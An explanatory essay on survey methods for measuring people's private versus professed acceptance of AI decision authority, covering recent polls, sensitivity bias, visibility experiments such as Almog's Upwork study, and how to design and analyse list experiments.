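# Measuring private and professed attitudes toward AI decision authority

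## What private and professed attitudes are, and why they can differ

A professed attitude is the view a person states when others can link the answer to that person, and a private attitude is the view the same person would state if nobody could. Survey researchers know the difference from subjects such as drug use and racial prejudice, where a candid answer can have bad consequences for the speaker. The difference may also matter for artificial intelligence (AI). Pollsters now ask how much decision authority AI systems should have, meaning the power to settle a matter rather than give advice that a person may ignore. For example, they ask whether people would let software refuse a loan, rank patients for surgery or pick a target for an air strike. The percentages they publish measure professed attitudes, and an ordinary poll cannot show whether private attitudes are the same.

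Suppose a hospital employee sorts referral letters for a skin clinic. At a staff meeting, she says that a doctor must always decide who gets an early appointment. The head physician is sitting across from her, two people on her team fear for their jobs, and she doesn't want to seem careless with patients. If no one could trace her answer back to her, she would say that an AI system could handle the routine letters alone and that doctors should keep the unusual ones. On a busy Friday, she sends out whatever appointment order the hospital's software proposes, without opening the letters.

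Her professed attitude is what she told the meeting, and her private attitude is what she would say if nobody could trace the answer to her. What she did on Friday is behaviour, which does not show on its own what her attitude is. She may trust the software, she may want to go home, or her employer may leave her no choice. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, which describes a survey from the summer of 2026, reports that 31% of employed US adults say their job requires them to use AI, and that 48% of daily users are worried about AI. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of the survey literature, also separates what people think about AI from what they feel and how they act. It adds that the vast majority of the survey questions in its database concern only what people think.

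People alter their answers to keep the peace with colleagues, look conscientious, or avoid making an interviewer uncomfortable. Survey researchers call the resulting error in an estimate sensitivity bias, and it can make support for AI look higher or lower than it is. In an office where managers praise every use of AI, for example, employees who distrust it have a reason to hide their view. Answers also depend on the audience. A woman from a hospital's skin clinic might sound much warmer about AI in front of the hospital's software supplier.

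### Four levels of decision authority

Her two statements also differ in what exactly they would hand over. At least four arrangements go under the name of "AI in decisions".

| Level | What happens | At the skin clinic |
|---|---|---|
| AI advises | A person settles the matter and may ignore the AI | The software marks a letter as urgent; a doctor assigns the date |
| AI decides unless a person objects | The AI's choice takes effect unless someone stops it in time | The date goes out at five o'clock unless a doctor changes it |
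| AI decides subject to appeal | The AI's choice takes effect, and the person affected can ask a human to reconsider | The patient receives the date and may contest it |
| AI decides finally | Nobody can overturn the AI's choice | The date stands |

An AI that only advises has no decision authority. Objection and appeal rules both let a human intervene, but an objection rule requires staff to act before the decision takes effect, while an appeal rule requires the person affected to act afterwards. A prisoner who appeals an AI system's refusal of parole may stay in prison while someone reviews the file.

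A formal right to intervene can also be worth very little. In *Beyond Killer Robots*, a study of attitudes toward military AI, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out that a human in the process needs to be able to understand what the system is doing, follow it in real time and intervene, rather than just have a nominal role. A doctor with ten minutes to review two hundred rankings will probably not object to any of them, even with the right to do so.

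A statement such as "40% support AI in medicine" means little unless it specifies the level of AI authority, the domain and the stakes. A person can, without contradiction, want AI to book appointments with no human involved, to read scans under a doctor's supervision, and to have no role in insurance claims. Whether a poll counts that person as supporting AI depends on which of these uses the poll asks about.

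### Answers to direct questions in 2025 and 2026

A direct question is an ordinary survey question whose answer reveals the respondent's position. The clearest recent set concerns medicine. For Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026), researchers surveyed 3,488 US adults between June 22 and 28, 2026, and asked about eight healthcare tasks. Pew sorts the answers into three groups: people open to AI acting alone, people open to it only with a "final review" by a human, and people who don't want it used for that task. Four of the tasks show the range, in percent:

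| Task | AI on its own | AI with a final human review | Not open to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating for a patient | 26 | 52 | 12 |
| Analyzing medical scans | 6 | 60 | 26 |
| Diagnosing a patient | 3 | 47 | 41 |
| Settling an insurance claim | 5 | 38 | 46 |

Half of Americans accept AI in diagnosis if we count the first two columns together, but almost none do if we count only the first. In the same survey, 60% said they were uncomfortable with AI for tasks like diagnoses and treatments, so some people are presumably open to AI in diagnosis even though it makes them uneasy. The middle column is also hard to place among the four levels, because a "final review" could mean that a doctor decides each case after seeing the AI's suggestion, or that a doctor skims a list and catches occasional mistakes.

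People may reject AI on its own because they doubt its accuracy, so Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) included a question that set that doubt aside. The poll reached 1,397 US adults by telephone, with live interviewers, between March 19 and 23, 2026. It asked people to suppose it "proven that an AI tool is more accurate than a human" at reading scans, and then to choose what they would rely on. Only 3% chose AI alone, 14% chose a human alone, and 81% chose a combination. This is strong evidence that people want to be able to say a human took part, but weaker evidence about authority, because choosing a combination doesn't show who should prevail when the radiologist and the program disagree.

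The Rutgers researchers surveyed 5,154 US adults online between July 5 and August 1, 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let an AI system decide, without human supervision, who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or an earlier medical procedure. Between 45% and 54%, depending on the decision, would keep AI out entirely. More people would let AI assist than decide alone, with 34% accepting its help in hiring and 26% in parole. The university's announcement doesn't include the question wording, and the respondents came from a commercial online pool, with quotas and weights used to make them resemble the country, so the exact figures are less reliable than the size of the drop in support from assisting to deciding.

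Questions about government tend to be vaguer. Axios' *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025) reported a Pew finding that 60% of Americans oppose AI having a role in decisions about how to govern the country. "A role" could mean preparing a budget forecast or holding a cabinet post. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported that about eight in ten US adults surveyed by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. Someone could agree with that and still be happy to let AI decide every routine referral, subject to appeal.

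Wording can also inflate support. König (2023), in *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government*, discusses 2021 surveys in which the share of respondents who seemed to approve of replacing members of parliament with AI ranged from about 45% in Germany and the Netherlands to 65% in Spain. The question proposed cutting the number of parliamentarians and giving their seats to an AI. As König notes, people who were fed up with politicians had good reason to say yes. In his own German survey, he asked separately about AI in public administration, AI that assists politicians and AI that decides in their place, and found people sceptical overall.

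Professed acceptance of something like AI decision authority is highest for military uses. Quinnipiac's interviewers asked US adults, "Do you support or oppose the military using AI to select military targets?" 36% supported it, 51% opposed it and 13% gave no opinion. Republicans supported it by 56% to 27%, and Democrats opposed it by 72% to 20%. The question left open whether an officer would approve each target.

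Jungherr and colleagues did vary that. In January 2026 the polling company Ipsos asked 9,000 people in nine countries to rate six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). One item read "AI is used to identify potential targets for future air strikes." Another, describing a defence system that "automatically detects and destroys enemy units on the battlefield without human intervention", drew the least support in all nine countries. Its average fell below the scale's midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. (One passage in the paper wrongly gives the midpoint as 3.5.) An average rating can't be converted into a percentage in favour, so these results aren't comparable with Quinnipiac's 36%.

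### Hidden support as a number

All of these figures are professed. The private counterpart requires another method, and the comparison between the two is a subtraction:

hidden support = share who privately accept AI authority − share who profess to accept it

Suppose that 22% of a hospital's staff openly say they accept AI making the final decision on routine referrals, and 31% privately accept it. Hidden support is then +9 percentage points. Now suppose that at a technology company whose directors talk about AI at every meeting, 48% of employees say they accept AI decisions on promotions, but only 36% privately do. Hidden support there is −12 points, because some employees profess an acceptance they don't privately hold.

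The number is a net figure. In the hospital, 12% of staff might hide their acceptance while 3% feign it to please the head of IT, which also comes to +9. So a value of zero doesn't prove that everybody was candid.

Both shares are estimates from samples, and a new sample of the same size would give a slightly different result because different people would answer. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. If there is no bias, about 95% of estimates fall within two standard errors of the true value. For a percentage from a simple random sample, the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share as a decimal and n is the number of people.

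The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) illustrates the calculation. Its June–July survey covered 1,320 US adults, so the formula gives a standard error of 1.38 points at a share of 50%. The centre estimates that weighting the sample to match the population increased the variance by a factor of 1.67. Multiplying the standard error by the square root of 1.67 gives 1.78 points. The centre's published margin of error, 3.48 points, is just under twice that.

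The standard error of a difference between two separate samples is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors. If each of the hospital's percentages comes from 1,000 people, their standard errors are about 1.3 and 1.5 points, and the standard error of the difference is about 2 points. With an estimate of +9 for hidden support, the true value could then plausibly be anywhere between 5 and 13 points. Methods that conceal individual answers usually add noise, which makes this range wider.

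The condition "if there is no bias" matters because a larger sample reduces chance error but not sensitivity bias. If ten thousand people all shade their answers toward "a doctor must decide", the survey gives a precise estimate of the attitudes they profess but a biased estimate of the ones they hold privately.

Two samples also need to be alike, or the subtraction compares different sorts of people. Researchers solve this with random assignment, in which chance alone decides which version of a question each respondent gets. The groups then resemble each other on average in age, politics and other traits, so a difference in support beyond what chance would produce can be attributed to the change in the question. In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues report an experiment of this kind in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China.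 One thing they varied was whether the enemy in the scenario was a terrorist group or an aggressive state, which had no significant effect on support. To estimate hidden support, researchers can ask one random group a direct question and another group a question that conceals each person's answer.

### Concealment, unsettled views and changed minds

The same person may give two different answers because they have no settled view, rather than because they are hiding one. Many people have never thought about who should rank referral letters, for example. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's February–March survey, 33% gave no answer or were not sure whether the federal government or the states should lead on regulating AI, compared with only 1% on whether the government had done too little or too much. When a survey has no "unsure" option, people without a view have to come up with one on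 the spot, and "a human should decide" is an easy answer. It sounds like caution under social pressure even when the person has no other opinion to conceal.

Asking people the same question twice helps to identify such answers. The centre interviewed 1,241 people in both of its 2026 surveys, which were four months apart. Their answers on how AI will affect the country correlated at 0.64, on a scale where 0 means that the first answer doesn't help to predict the second and 1 means that it predicts the second exactly. The attitude was fairly stable, but answers still varied a good deal. Such variation goes in both directions and largely cancels out in the total, whereas concealment pushes answers toward the side that is safer to state.

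Professed attitudes can change because people change their minds or because they become more willing to say what they already thought. Between the two surveys, opposition to new data centres in the respondent's own area rose from 49% to 61%, and it rose by about the same amount among people who took part in both. Many respondents may have come to dislike data centres, but some may have disliked them in February and felt free to say so only once their neighbours did. Both surveys used a direct question and so measured only professed attitudes. Distinguishing the two explanations would require an estimate of private attitudes on both dates. Private opposition would have risen along with professed opposition if people had changed their minds, whereas it would have been high from the start, and the gap would have closed, if they had only become more outspoken.

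### Why a concealed majority could matter

Suppose 40% of the hospital's staff openly accept AI decisions on routine referrals, while 55% accept them privately. Anyone who judges by what colleagues say will conclude that acceptance is a minority view, which gives those who privately accept the decisions a reason to keep quiet. If the hospital then publishes an anonymous survey, they learn that most of their colleagues agree with them. Several may speak up together, making it easier for others, and open acceptance could pass 50% within days without anyone changing their opinion. How far it rises depends on how many others each person needs to see speak up first. Dreksler and colleagues note that climate researchers already track both people's support for action and how much support they think others have, and suggest similar work on AI.

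Most Americans could privately favor giving AI final authority only if a large share of them concealed that view. Only 3% are open to AI making diagnoses on its own, so hidden support would need to exceed 47 percentage points to make a majority. On military targeting, Quinnipiac's figure is 36%, so a little over 14 points would be enough, and some of those could come from the 13% who gave no opinion. A silent majority is perhaps most likely for intermediate arrangements, where AI decides unless a person objects or where its decisions can be appealed. Neither Pew's answer options on diagnosis nor Quinnipiac's on scans list these arrangements separately, so the polls don't measure even professed support for them.

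## Writing the question and testing whether people shade their answers

Researchers first need a sentence describing an arrangement, such as AI decisions with a right of appeal, to find out whether people privately accept it. This sentence is the sensitive item, the statement or question to which they want to know what share of people would truthfully say yes. The same item is used in the direct question and in any version that conceals people's answers, so a vague item makes both measurements unreliable.

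### Wording the item

A poor item for the skin clinic would be "AI should play a role in healthcare decisions." A doctor who wants software to flag urgent letters can agree with that, and so can someone who wants software to replace the doctor. A better item would be "At a skin clinic, an AI system rather than a clerk should set the dates of routine appointments, and patients should be able to ask staff to change them."

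The second version names the decision, the level of authority (the date takes effect, subject to appeal) and the alternative, a clerk. If we replace "clerk" with "doctor", some people will probably change their answer, because they trust doctors more or think the decision must be more serious if a doctor normally makes it.

People may reject a detailed item because of one detail. Someone who says no may dislike AI, or may think that appeals will overload the staff. Researchers can separate these reasons by randomly assigning people to different versions of the item. One group reads the item with the right of appeal, another reads that nobody can change the date, and the difference in agreement is the effect of the right of appeal. Testing all four levels of authority this way takes four groups, so each group is smaller and each estimate is noisier.

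People also make assumptions about anything the item leaves out, such as how often the AI makes mistakes. Quinnipiac's pollsters dealt with this by telling people to suppose that the AI was more accurate than a human. Researchers who do the same need to include the statement in both the direct and the concealed version. Otherwise the estimate of hidden support will include the effect of the statement itself.

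Some researchers add a short introduction that makes every answer sound acceptable, such as "Hospitals differ in how they set appointments." *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025), a review of why people misreport and how researchers can address it, recommends keeping these introductions under 25 words and avoiding moral adjectives like "responsible". The evidence it cites on them is mixed. Näher and Krumpal (2012) found no consistent effect of forgiving wording across four sensitive subjects, and Kaplan and Yu (2015) found that such wording could make a subject seem more sensitive, especially to interviewers.

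### The comparison people have in mind

People can answer even a precise question differently depending on what they were thinking about just before. Florian Stoeckel of the University of Exeter and three colleagues asked more than 11,000 people in eight European countries how likely they thought they were to face discrimination in public-sector hiring if AI systems made the selection, and how likely if human recruiters did. The researchers randomized the order of the two questions.

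People who answered the AI question first were more worried about human recruiters, according to the University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers*. The university's companion announcement, *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making*, reports that people who had first thought about human bias saw AI as less of a problem.

Both shifts make AI look better by comparison. The announcements don't give the size of either shift, so we don't know whether they would matter much in a poll. Worry about discrimination is also different from opposition to AI authority, since a person could think AI is less biased and still want a human to do the hiring. Stoeckel warns that people who want to increase acceptance of AI may dwell on human failings rather than show that a particular system is fair.

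Question order can change people's answers even when nobody is hiding anything, which can mislead researchers who are looking for hidden support. Suppose 30% of people accept AI decisions on job applications, both openly and privately. Researchers ask one group directly, right after a question about biased recruiters, which raises agreement to 35%. They give another group the concealed version at the start of its questionnaire, where agreement stays at 30%. Subtracting the direct result from the concealed one gives hidden support of −5 points, even though everyone was candid. To avoid this, both groups should answer the same questions in the same order until they reach the sensitive item.

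### Four conditions for sensitivity bias

Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, argue that people shade an answer only if four conditions all hold:

1. The respondent has someone in mind whose opinion matters. This may be an interviewer, a spouse, an employer or the government, and it may also be the respondent.
2. The respondent thinks that this person could learn the answer, exactly or approximately.
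3. The respondent thinks that this person prefers a particular answer.
4. The respondent expects a cost for giving a different one, such as embarrassment, a fine or violence.

All four conditions concern what respondents believe. If nurses think the head physician reads their survey answers, the second condition holds even if the hospital's survey is secure.

Blair and colleagues define sensitivity bias as the share who say yes to a direct question minus the share for whom yes is the true answer. If nothing else distorts the answers, hidden support is the same number with the opposite sign. When the only misreporting comes from people who deny a view they hold,

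hidden support = share who privately accept × fraction of them who deny it

Hidden support for a view can be large only if many people hold it and many of them conceal it. If 40% of a hospital's staff privately accept AI decisions and a quarter of those people deny it, 30% will say they accept them when asked directly, and hidden support is +10 points. If only 8% privately accept them, hidden support can't exceed 8 points, even if all of them deny it.

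The next table applies the conditions to AI authority. Its entries are guesses, which researchers would have to check by asking people in each group what they think others want to hear.

| Group | Whose opinion matters | Could they learn the answer? | Answer they probably prefer | Cost of a different answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | The interviewer, if there is one; otherwise mostly the respondent | Yes by telephone, hardly in an anonymous online poll | Unclear, perhaps "a human should decide" | Slight embarrassment |
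| Judges | Other judges, lawyers, and voters where judges stand for election | Often, because a court has few judges | "A judge must decide" | Loss of reputation or office |
| Doctors | Colleagues, patients, hospital managers | Possibly, in a staff survey | Colleagues may prefer "a doctor must decide"; managers may want the AI used | Doubts about competence, or conflict with management |
| Technology workers | Managers and teammates | Possibly, if the employer runs the survey | Enthusiasm for AI | A poor review or a missed promotion |

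For the general public, the second and fourth conditions look weak, so I'd expect little bias in anonymous polls.

Using an interviewer makes some difference to how accurately people answer. In a Norwegian experiment by Kleven and Bergseteren (2023), which Bursztyn and colleagues describe, 4.2% of people interviewed by telephone overreported voting, compared with 2.8% of people who answered online.

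Judges seem to respond to an audience. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, cites work by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang showing that judges change how they use algorithmic recommendations when public scrutiny increases. But scrutiny is closely tied to the timing of re-election, so the judges' incentives change along with their audience. For doctors, Almog cites an experiment with hypothetical cases by Yang and colleagues (2025), in which physicians thought that colleagues who relied on generative AI had weaker clinical skills. That supports the third and fourth conditions, at least where other doctors are the audience. The row for technology workers is based only on reasoning about their incentives.

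Making answers anonymous won't remove a respondent's wish to think well of herself. A doctor who prides herself on her independent judgment may not want to admit, even to herself, that she'd let software decide, so she may give a flattering answer even when nobody could trace it to her.

### Varying who can see the answer

The simplest test for shading is to randomly vary who respondents think will see their answers, and check whether the answers change. A hospital could tell a random half of its staff that only a university team will see their answers, and the other half that the head physician will receive them with names attached, keeping everything else the same. If 34% of the first half accept AI decisions on routine referrals and 25% of the second half do, the prospect of the head physician reading the answers lowers professed acceptance by 9 points. With 500 people in each half, the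 standard error of that difference is about 3 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

The test measures the effect of one particular audience. People in the first half may still shade their answers if they don't trust the promise of anonymity, and they have some reason not to. Bursztyn and colleagues cite Sweeney's finding that postcode, gender and date of birth are enough to identify 87% of the US population. They also warn that stressing anonymity heavily can make a question seem more sensitive. One remedy is to collect only totals. Grigorieff and colleagues (2020) did this with online petitions, counting the signatures from each experimental group without knowing who had signed.

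### Almog's experiment on Upwork

David Almog of Northwestern University ran a visibility test with real jobs, measuring what people did rather than what they said in a survey. In July 2025 he hired 450 US freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace for contract work, to categorise 50 blurred images each. For every image, a worker chose one of 16 categories, such as bear or bicycle, and then saw an AI system's recommendation. If the two differed, the worker could keep the first answer or switch to the AI's. Almog told the workers the AI was right 85% of the time.

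The job paid $10, and 30% of the workers would get an offer to do it again for $20. A human resources (HR) specialist would score the workers to help decide who got the offer. Almog randomly divided the workers into three groups of about 150. The specialist would see how many of each worker's final answers were correct and, for two of the groups, how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer. Almog told all the workers that the specialist had been instructed to consider only how accurate each worker would be at the same task with the same AI help. Under those instructions, workers had no reason to avoid the AI when it was probably right.

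They avoided it anyway. The right-hand column below combines the two groups whose switching was visible.

| | Switching hidden | Switching visible |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer, all images | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switched, when the AI disagreed | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| Correct before seeing the AI's answer | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Correct in the end | 79.1% | 76.4% |

The 4.3-point drop in switching has a standard error of 1.4, so the true effect is plausibly between about 1.5 and 7 points. The small difference in accuracy before workers saw the AI's answer could easily be due to chance. Workers whose switching was visible took about two seconds longer over their first choice, but this didn't make them more accurate.

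Almog found no sign that workers whose switching was visible were ignoring the AI's bad recommendations in particular. Visibility reduced their accuracy gain about as much as ignoring good and bad advice at random would have. In a simulation, he cancelled at random 14% of the switches made by the group whose switching was hidden. That group's accuracy gain from the AI fell from 23.8 points to 20.4, almost exactly the 20.3 points that the visible group gained.

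#### The failed reassurance

Almog expected workers to worry less if the specialist already thought well of them, so he told one of the two visible groups that the specialist knew they had been carefully selected and had good records on Upwork. Switching fell by 4.6 points in that group and by 4.0 points in the group without the reassurance, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Workers often said afterwards that the reassurance had raised the specialist's expectations, and that they used less AI to try to meet them.

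He also asked the workers which of three strengths they would like the firm to mention in public feedback on their profiles. Confidence in their own judgment was the choice of 11.9% when the feedback would not reveal their use of AI, and of 25.8% when he said it would show whether they had used AI more than average. But he had also reminded the second group that heavy use might concern future employers, so the result is stronger evidence of what people want to defend once someone has raised the concern than of what they worry about unprompted.

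This part of the experiment also shows that visibility tests can harm people by exposing them. Northwestern's ethics committee was concerned about the feedback, so Almog asked the workers whether they wanted it to include their AI use. About 30% objected, and he removed that information for everyone.

#### The penalty workers imposed

The workers' fear was reasonable, judging by how they scored each other. Almog asked 93 of the rehired workers, all of whom had themselves worked while an evaluator could see their AI use, to score 20 profiles of other workers, each showing accuracy and AI use. They earned more if the person they were later paired with gave more correct answers, so they had a financial reason to care only about future accuracy. On average, an extra percentage point of accuracy raised a profile's score by 1 point, while an extra percentage point of AI use lowered it by 0.36.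 Accepting three more recommendations therefore lowered a worker's score slightly more than giving one more wrong answer.

Part of this penalty may come from a sensible guess about skill. If two workers both end up with 80% correct, the one who switched less probably got more answers right without help. The evaluators may have expected that skill to carry over to the next job.

Almog's model shows how a penalty changes decisions. A worker who cares only about accuracy should switch whenever

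p ≤ κ

where p is the worker's confidence in the first answer and κ is the probability that the AI is right. If an evaluator penalises switching, the worker should switch only when

p ≤ κ − λ

where λ is the penalty for switching, measured in accuracy. As an illustration, take κ as 0.85 and λ as the 0.36 that the workers imposed on each other. The cutoff falls from 0.85 to 0.49. A worker who is 60% sure of having seen a bear would then stick with "bear", although the AI's answer is more likely to be correct.

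#### Advice and authority

The experiment is strong evidence that an audience changes how people use AI advice. It is much weaker evidence about decision authority, because the AI only advised, in terms of the four levels, and the workers made the final decision on every image. Someone may follow advice nearly every time and still insist on the right to ignore it.

A version about authority would let workers accept the AI's answers for all 50 images without seeing them, and would vary whether the evaluator learned of that choice. Handing over the task would have been a good decision for most of Almog's workers. None was more accurate than the AI when working alone, and even with its help and nobody watching, only 24.7% exceeded its 85% accuracy. If far more people handed over the task in private than in public, that would be evidence of a hidden willingness to cede authority, at least when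 the task is identifying blurred images.

Money isn't necessary for the effect. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (Almog, 2025), 220 people did the same kind of task and then joined a short video call to learn whether they had won a bonus. Half of them knew in advance that the caller would also compare their AI use with the average. The comparison didn't affect their earnings, but this group used the AI 4.5 points less than the other half and was 2.7 points less accurate. Minority participants reacted more strongly, but Almog found no such difference on Upwork, so it may have been a chance result or specific to video calls.

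### Pressure in both directions

Other research finds that people think less of AI users. Almog cites experiments by Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) that found workplace penalties for using AI, and a university survey in which students underreported their use. His earlier paper cites Awuah and colleagues (2025), who found that evaluators tended to mark down job applications written by a language model, although AI authorship was not one of their criteria. These studies all concern AI as a tool, so they only indirectly support the idea that people hide a willingness to give AI authority.

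Pressure can also favour AI. In Almog's model, an evaluator who rewards reliance makes λ negative, and workers then switch to the AI's answer even when their own is more likely to be right, which also lowers accuracy. Almog cites two studies of real institutions that are consistent with this. Albright (2024) found signs that an algorithm's recommendation can protect a judge's reputation when a decision turns out badly, which gives judges a reason to follow it. Grimon and Mills (2025) studied child protection workers whose managers encouraged them to consult an AI tool in team meetings, and found that decisions improved. Almog suggests that the encouragement may have reduced the stigma of using the tool. Neither study shows people professing more support for AI than they feel, so there is less evidence for that than for concealment.

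Because hidden support is a net figure, opposite pressures on two groups can cancel out. Imagine a company with equal numbers of engineers and lawyers:

| | Profess acceptance | Privately accept | Hidden support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 50% | 40% | −10 points |
| Lawyers | 20% | 30% | +10 points |
| Whole company | 35% | 35% | 0 |

It's therefore worth deciding in advance which groups probably face opposite pressures, and making each of them large enough to analyse separately.

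Asking employees directly whether they hide or exaggerate their use of AI doesn't solve the problem, because they may shade that answer too. An engineer who exaggerates his use to impress his manager has the same reason to deny exaggerating. Even a truthful answer would only describe his use of AI, not how much authority he thinks it should have.

### When an indirect method is worth its cost

In a list experiment, one of the indirect methods that conceal each person's answer, people report how many statements on a list apply to them, but not which. A researcher who wants to know the share who privately accept AI authority has to choose between a direct question with some bias and a list experiment with more chance error. The usual way to compare them is by total error:

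total error = √(bias² + standard error²)

With 1,000 respondents and a share near 50%, a direct question has a standard error of about 1.6 points. If its bias is 3 points, its total error is 3.4, and if its bias is 8 points, its total error is 8.2. According to *Errata*, a list of corrections to the paper by Blair and colleagues, a list experiment with 1,000 respondents is preferable only if the bias of the direct question exceeds 5.6 points. With 2,000 respondents, the bias must exceed 3.9 points. These two values fit a simple approximation for a sample of n people:

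break-even bias ≈ 5.6 × √(1,000 / n)

In a hospital survey with 500 respondents, the bias would have to be about 8 points for an indirect question to do better than a direct one. Blair and colleagues found that biases are typically smaller than 10 points, so many surveys of that size would do better with a direct question.

This calculation optimistically assumes that the list experiment is unbiased. Bursztyn and colleagues looked for studies that checked survey answers against records on the same individuals. In one, by Markhof and colleagues (2025), 85% of Ugandan firms that had evaded tax denied it when asked directly. But about 18% of the firms that the list experiment counted as evaders were honest, compared with 5% for the direct question, and the researchers attributed this to the complexity of the list task. The direct question also did better in the only other check of this kind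 they found, which was on voting. No one has records of private attitudes toward AI authority, so researchers can't check those answers in the same way.

The choice of method also depends on why people shade their answers. Bursztyn and colleagues distinguish fear of material consequences, such as losing a job, from concern about what others think and concern about self-image. Concealing individual answers, as a list experiment does, can help with the first two. Respondents still know what they are admitting, so for self-image Bursztyn and colleagues suggest forgiving wording or questions about other people.

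A reasonable rule is to check the four conditions first and use an anonymous direct question if one is clearly missing. If all four seem to hold, a visibility test gives a rough estimate of how large the bias could be. An indirect method is worth using if that estimate is above the break-even value for the available sample, respondents can follow the instructions, and their main concern is what someone else might learn.

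In the hospital example, naming the head physician as the audience changed the answers by 9 points. That is well above the break-even value of 5.6 points for 1,000 staff, so a list experiment could estimate private acceptance better than a direct question. It would still estimate hidden support poorly, because that requires subtracting the result of a direct question. The break-even value implies a standard error of about 5.8 points for the list experiment. A direct question put to another 1,000 people has a standard error of 1.6 points, which brings the standard error of the difference to 6 points. If the true gap were 9 points, the estimate could easily fall anywhere from −3 to 21.

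## Running a list experiment

In a list experiment, researchers randomly split respondents into two groups. One group reads a short list of harmless statements, and the other reads the same list plus the sensitive item. Respondents report how many statements they agree with, but not which ones. Because the groups are random, they should agree with about the same number of harmless statements on average, so any difference between their average counts comes from the sensitive item. If the average is 2.03 for the short list and 2.34 for the long one, about 31% of people agree with the sensitive item.

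A nurse who answers "3" on the long list doesn't reveal her opinion of AI, but her answer also contains much less information than a yes or no. Half the sample never sees the sensitive item, and the other half gives only a total that includes other statements. With 2,000 people, Blair and colleagues calculate a standard error of 1.10 points for a direct question and 4.09 points for a typical list experiment. The list experiment would need about 28,000 people to be as precise as the direct question is with 2,000. Researchers can make a list experiment more precise than the typical one, partly by choosing the harmless statements well.

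### Choosing the harmless statements

Here is a list for hospital staff, with the skin-clinic item from the previous section as the fifth statement. The instruction reads: "How many of these statements do you agree with? Please give only the number. For example, if you agree with two of them, answer 2."

1. Patients should be able to find out how long they will probably wait for an appointment.
2. Clinics should stop reminding patients of their appointments.
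3. The hospital should build more parking spaces for staff.
4. The hospital should pay part of the bus fare of staff who leave their cars at home.
5. At a skin clinic, an AI system rather than a clerk should set the dates of routine appointments, and patients should be able to ask staff to change them.

A random half of the staff sees only the first four statements. The survey software shuffles the order for each person, so the AI statement isn't always last.

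Nearly everyone will agree with the first statement and hardly anyone with the second, so few people will answer 0 or give the highest number. The third and fourth tend to appeal to different people, because drivers want parking and bus passengers want cheaper fares. This follows the usual advice. Rinken, Pasadas-del-Amo and Trujillo-Carmona (2024), in *A Scent of Strategy*, summarise it as one common item, one rare item and two that exclude each other, with no sensitive items among them. But if the last two strictly excluded each other, nobody could consistently agree with all four harmless statements, so an answer of 4 on the long list would reveal agreement with the AI item. Some staff will want both parking and cheaper fares, which avoids this problem.

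All five statements are opinions about running a hospital, so the AI item doesn't stand out. Colleagues also can't check which of these opinions a respondent holds. By contrast, *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?* (Newton, 2025), a survey of British students, included a harmless statement about wearing glasses or contact lenses for reading, and a flatmate would know whether that was true.

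Researchers should also test the list on a small group first. They can ask participants which harmless statements they agree with, to check that many agree with the one meant to be common and few with the one meant to be rare. They can also ask participants how they arrived at their number, because some people misunderstand the task.

### From counts to a percentage

The estimate is a subtraction:

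share who accept = average count on the long list − average count on the short list

Its standard error is

√(s₁²/n₁ + s₀²/n₀)

where n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of people who saw the long and short lists, and s₁² and s₀² are the variances of their counts. A variance is the average squared distance from the group's mean.

Suppose that 1,000 staff take part, 500 with each list, and give these invented answers:

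| Count | Short list (people) | Long list (people) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | 67 | 47 |
| 2 | 347 | 260 |
| 3 | 79 | 162 |
| 4 | 4 | 28 |
| 5 | – | 1 |
| Average | 2.028 | 2.340 |
| Variance | 0.35 | 0.56 |

The difference between the averages is 0.312, so an estimated 31% of staff privately accept AI decisions on appointments. The standard error is √(0.56/500 + 0.35/500), or 4.3 points, so the true share is plausibly between 23% and 40%.

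Suppose that 22% of another 1,000 staff say yes to a direct question, with a standard error of 1.3 points. Hidden support, the difference between the list and direct estimates, is then about 9 points. Its standard error is 4.5 points, so the true value could be anywhere from roughly 0 to 18.

Much of the precision comes from the parking and bus statements, because people who agree with one tend to disagree with the other. In this example, 60% of staff want more parking, 45% want bus funding, and 12% want both. If the two opinions were unrelated, 27% would want both, people's counts would vary more, and the standard error of the list estimate would be 5.5 points instead of 4.3. Blair and colleagues report that following the standard advice on harmless items reduces the variance of the estimate by 40% to 55%.

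### Two assumptions

The subtraction gives the right answer only if two assumptions hold. First, adding the sensitive item must not change how people respond to the other statements. Second, people must count the sensitive item truthfully.

Rinken and colleagues seem to have found a breach of the first assumption. In 2020 they asked 1,965 people in Spain how many groups on a list they felt antipathy toward. The short list contained labour unionists, multi-millionaires, compulsive gamblers and drug dealers, and the long list added immigrants. Left-wing respondents who saw the long list gave a lower average count than those who saw the short one, which implies that minus 11% of them disliked immigrants. When asked directly, 5% said they did.

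A share can't be negative, so something other than honest counting must have produced this result. It may be chance, since the estimate differs from zero only by the lenient standard of a 90% interval. Rinken and colleagues think some left-wing respondents wanted to leave no doubt that they had nothing against immigrants, so they reduced their count by more than one. Someone who feels strongly that machines should never make decisions about patients might do the same, answering "1" to the hospital list when the honest count is 2.

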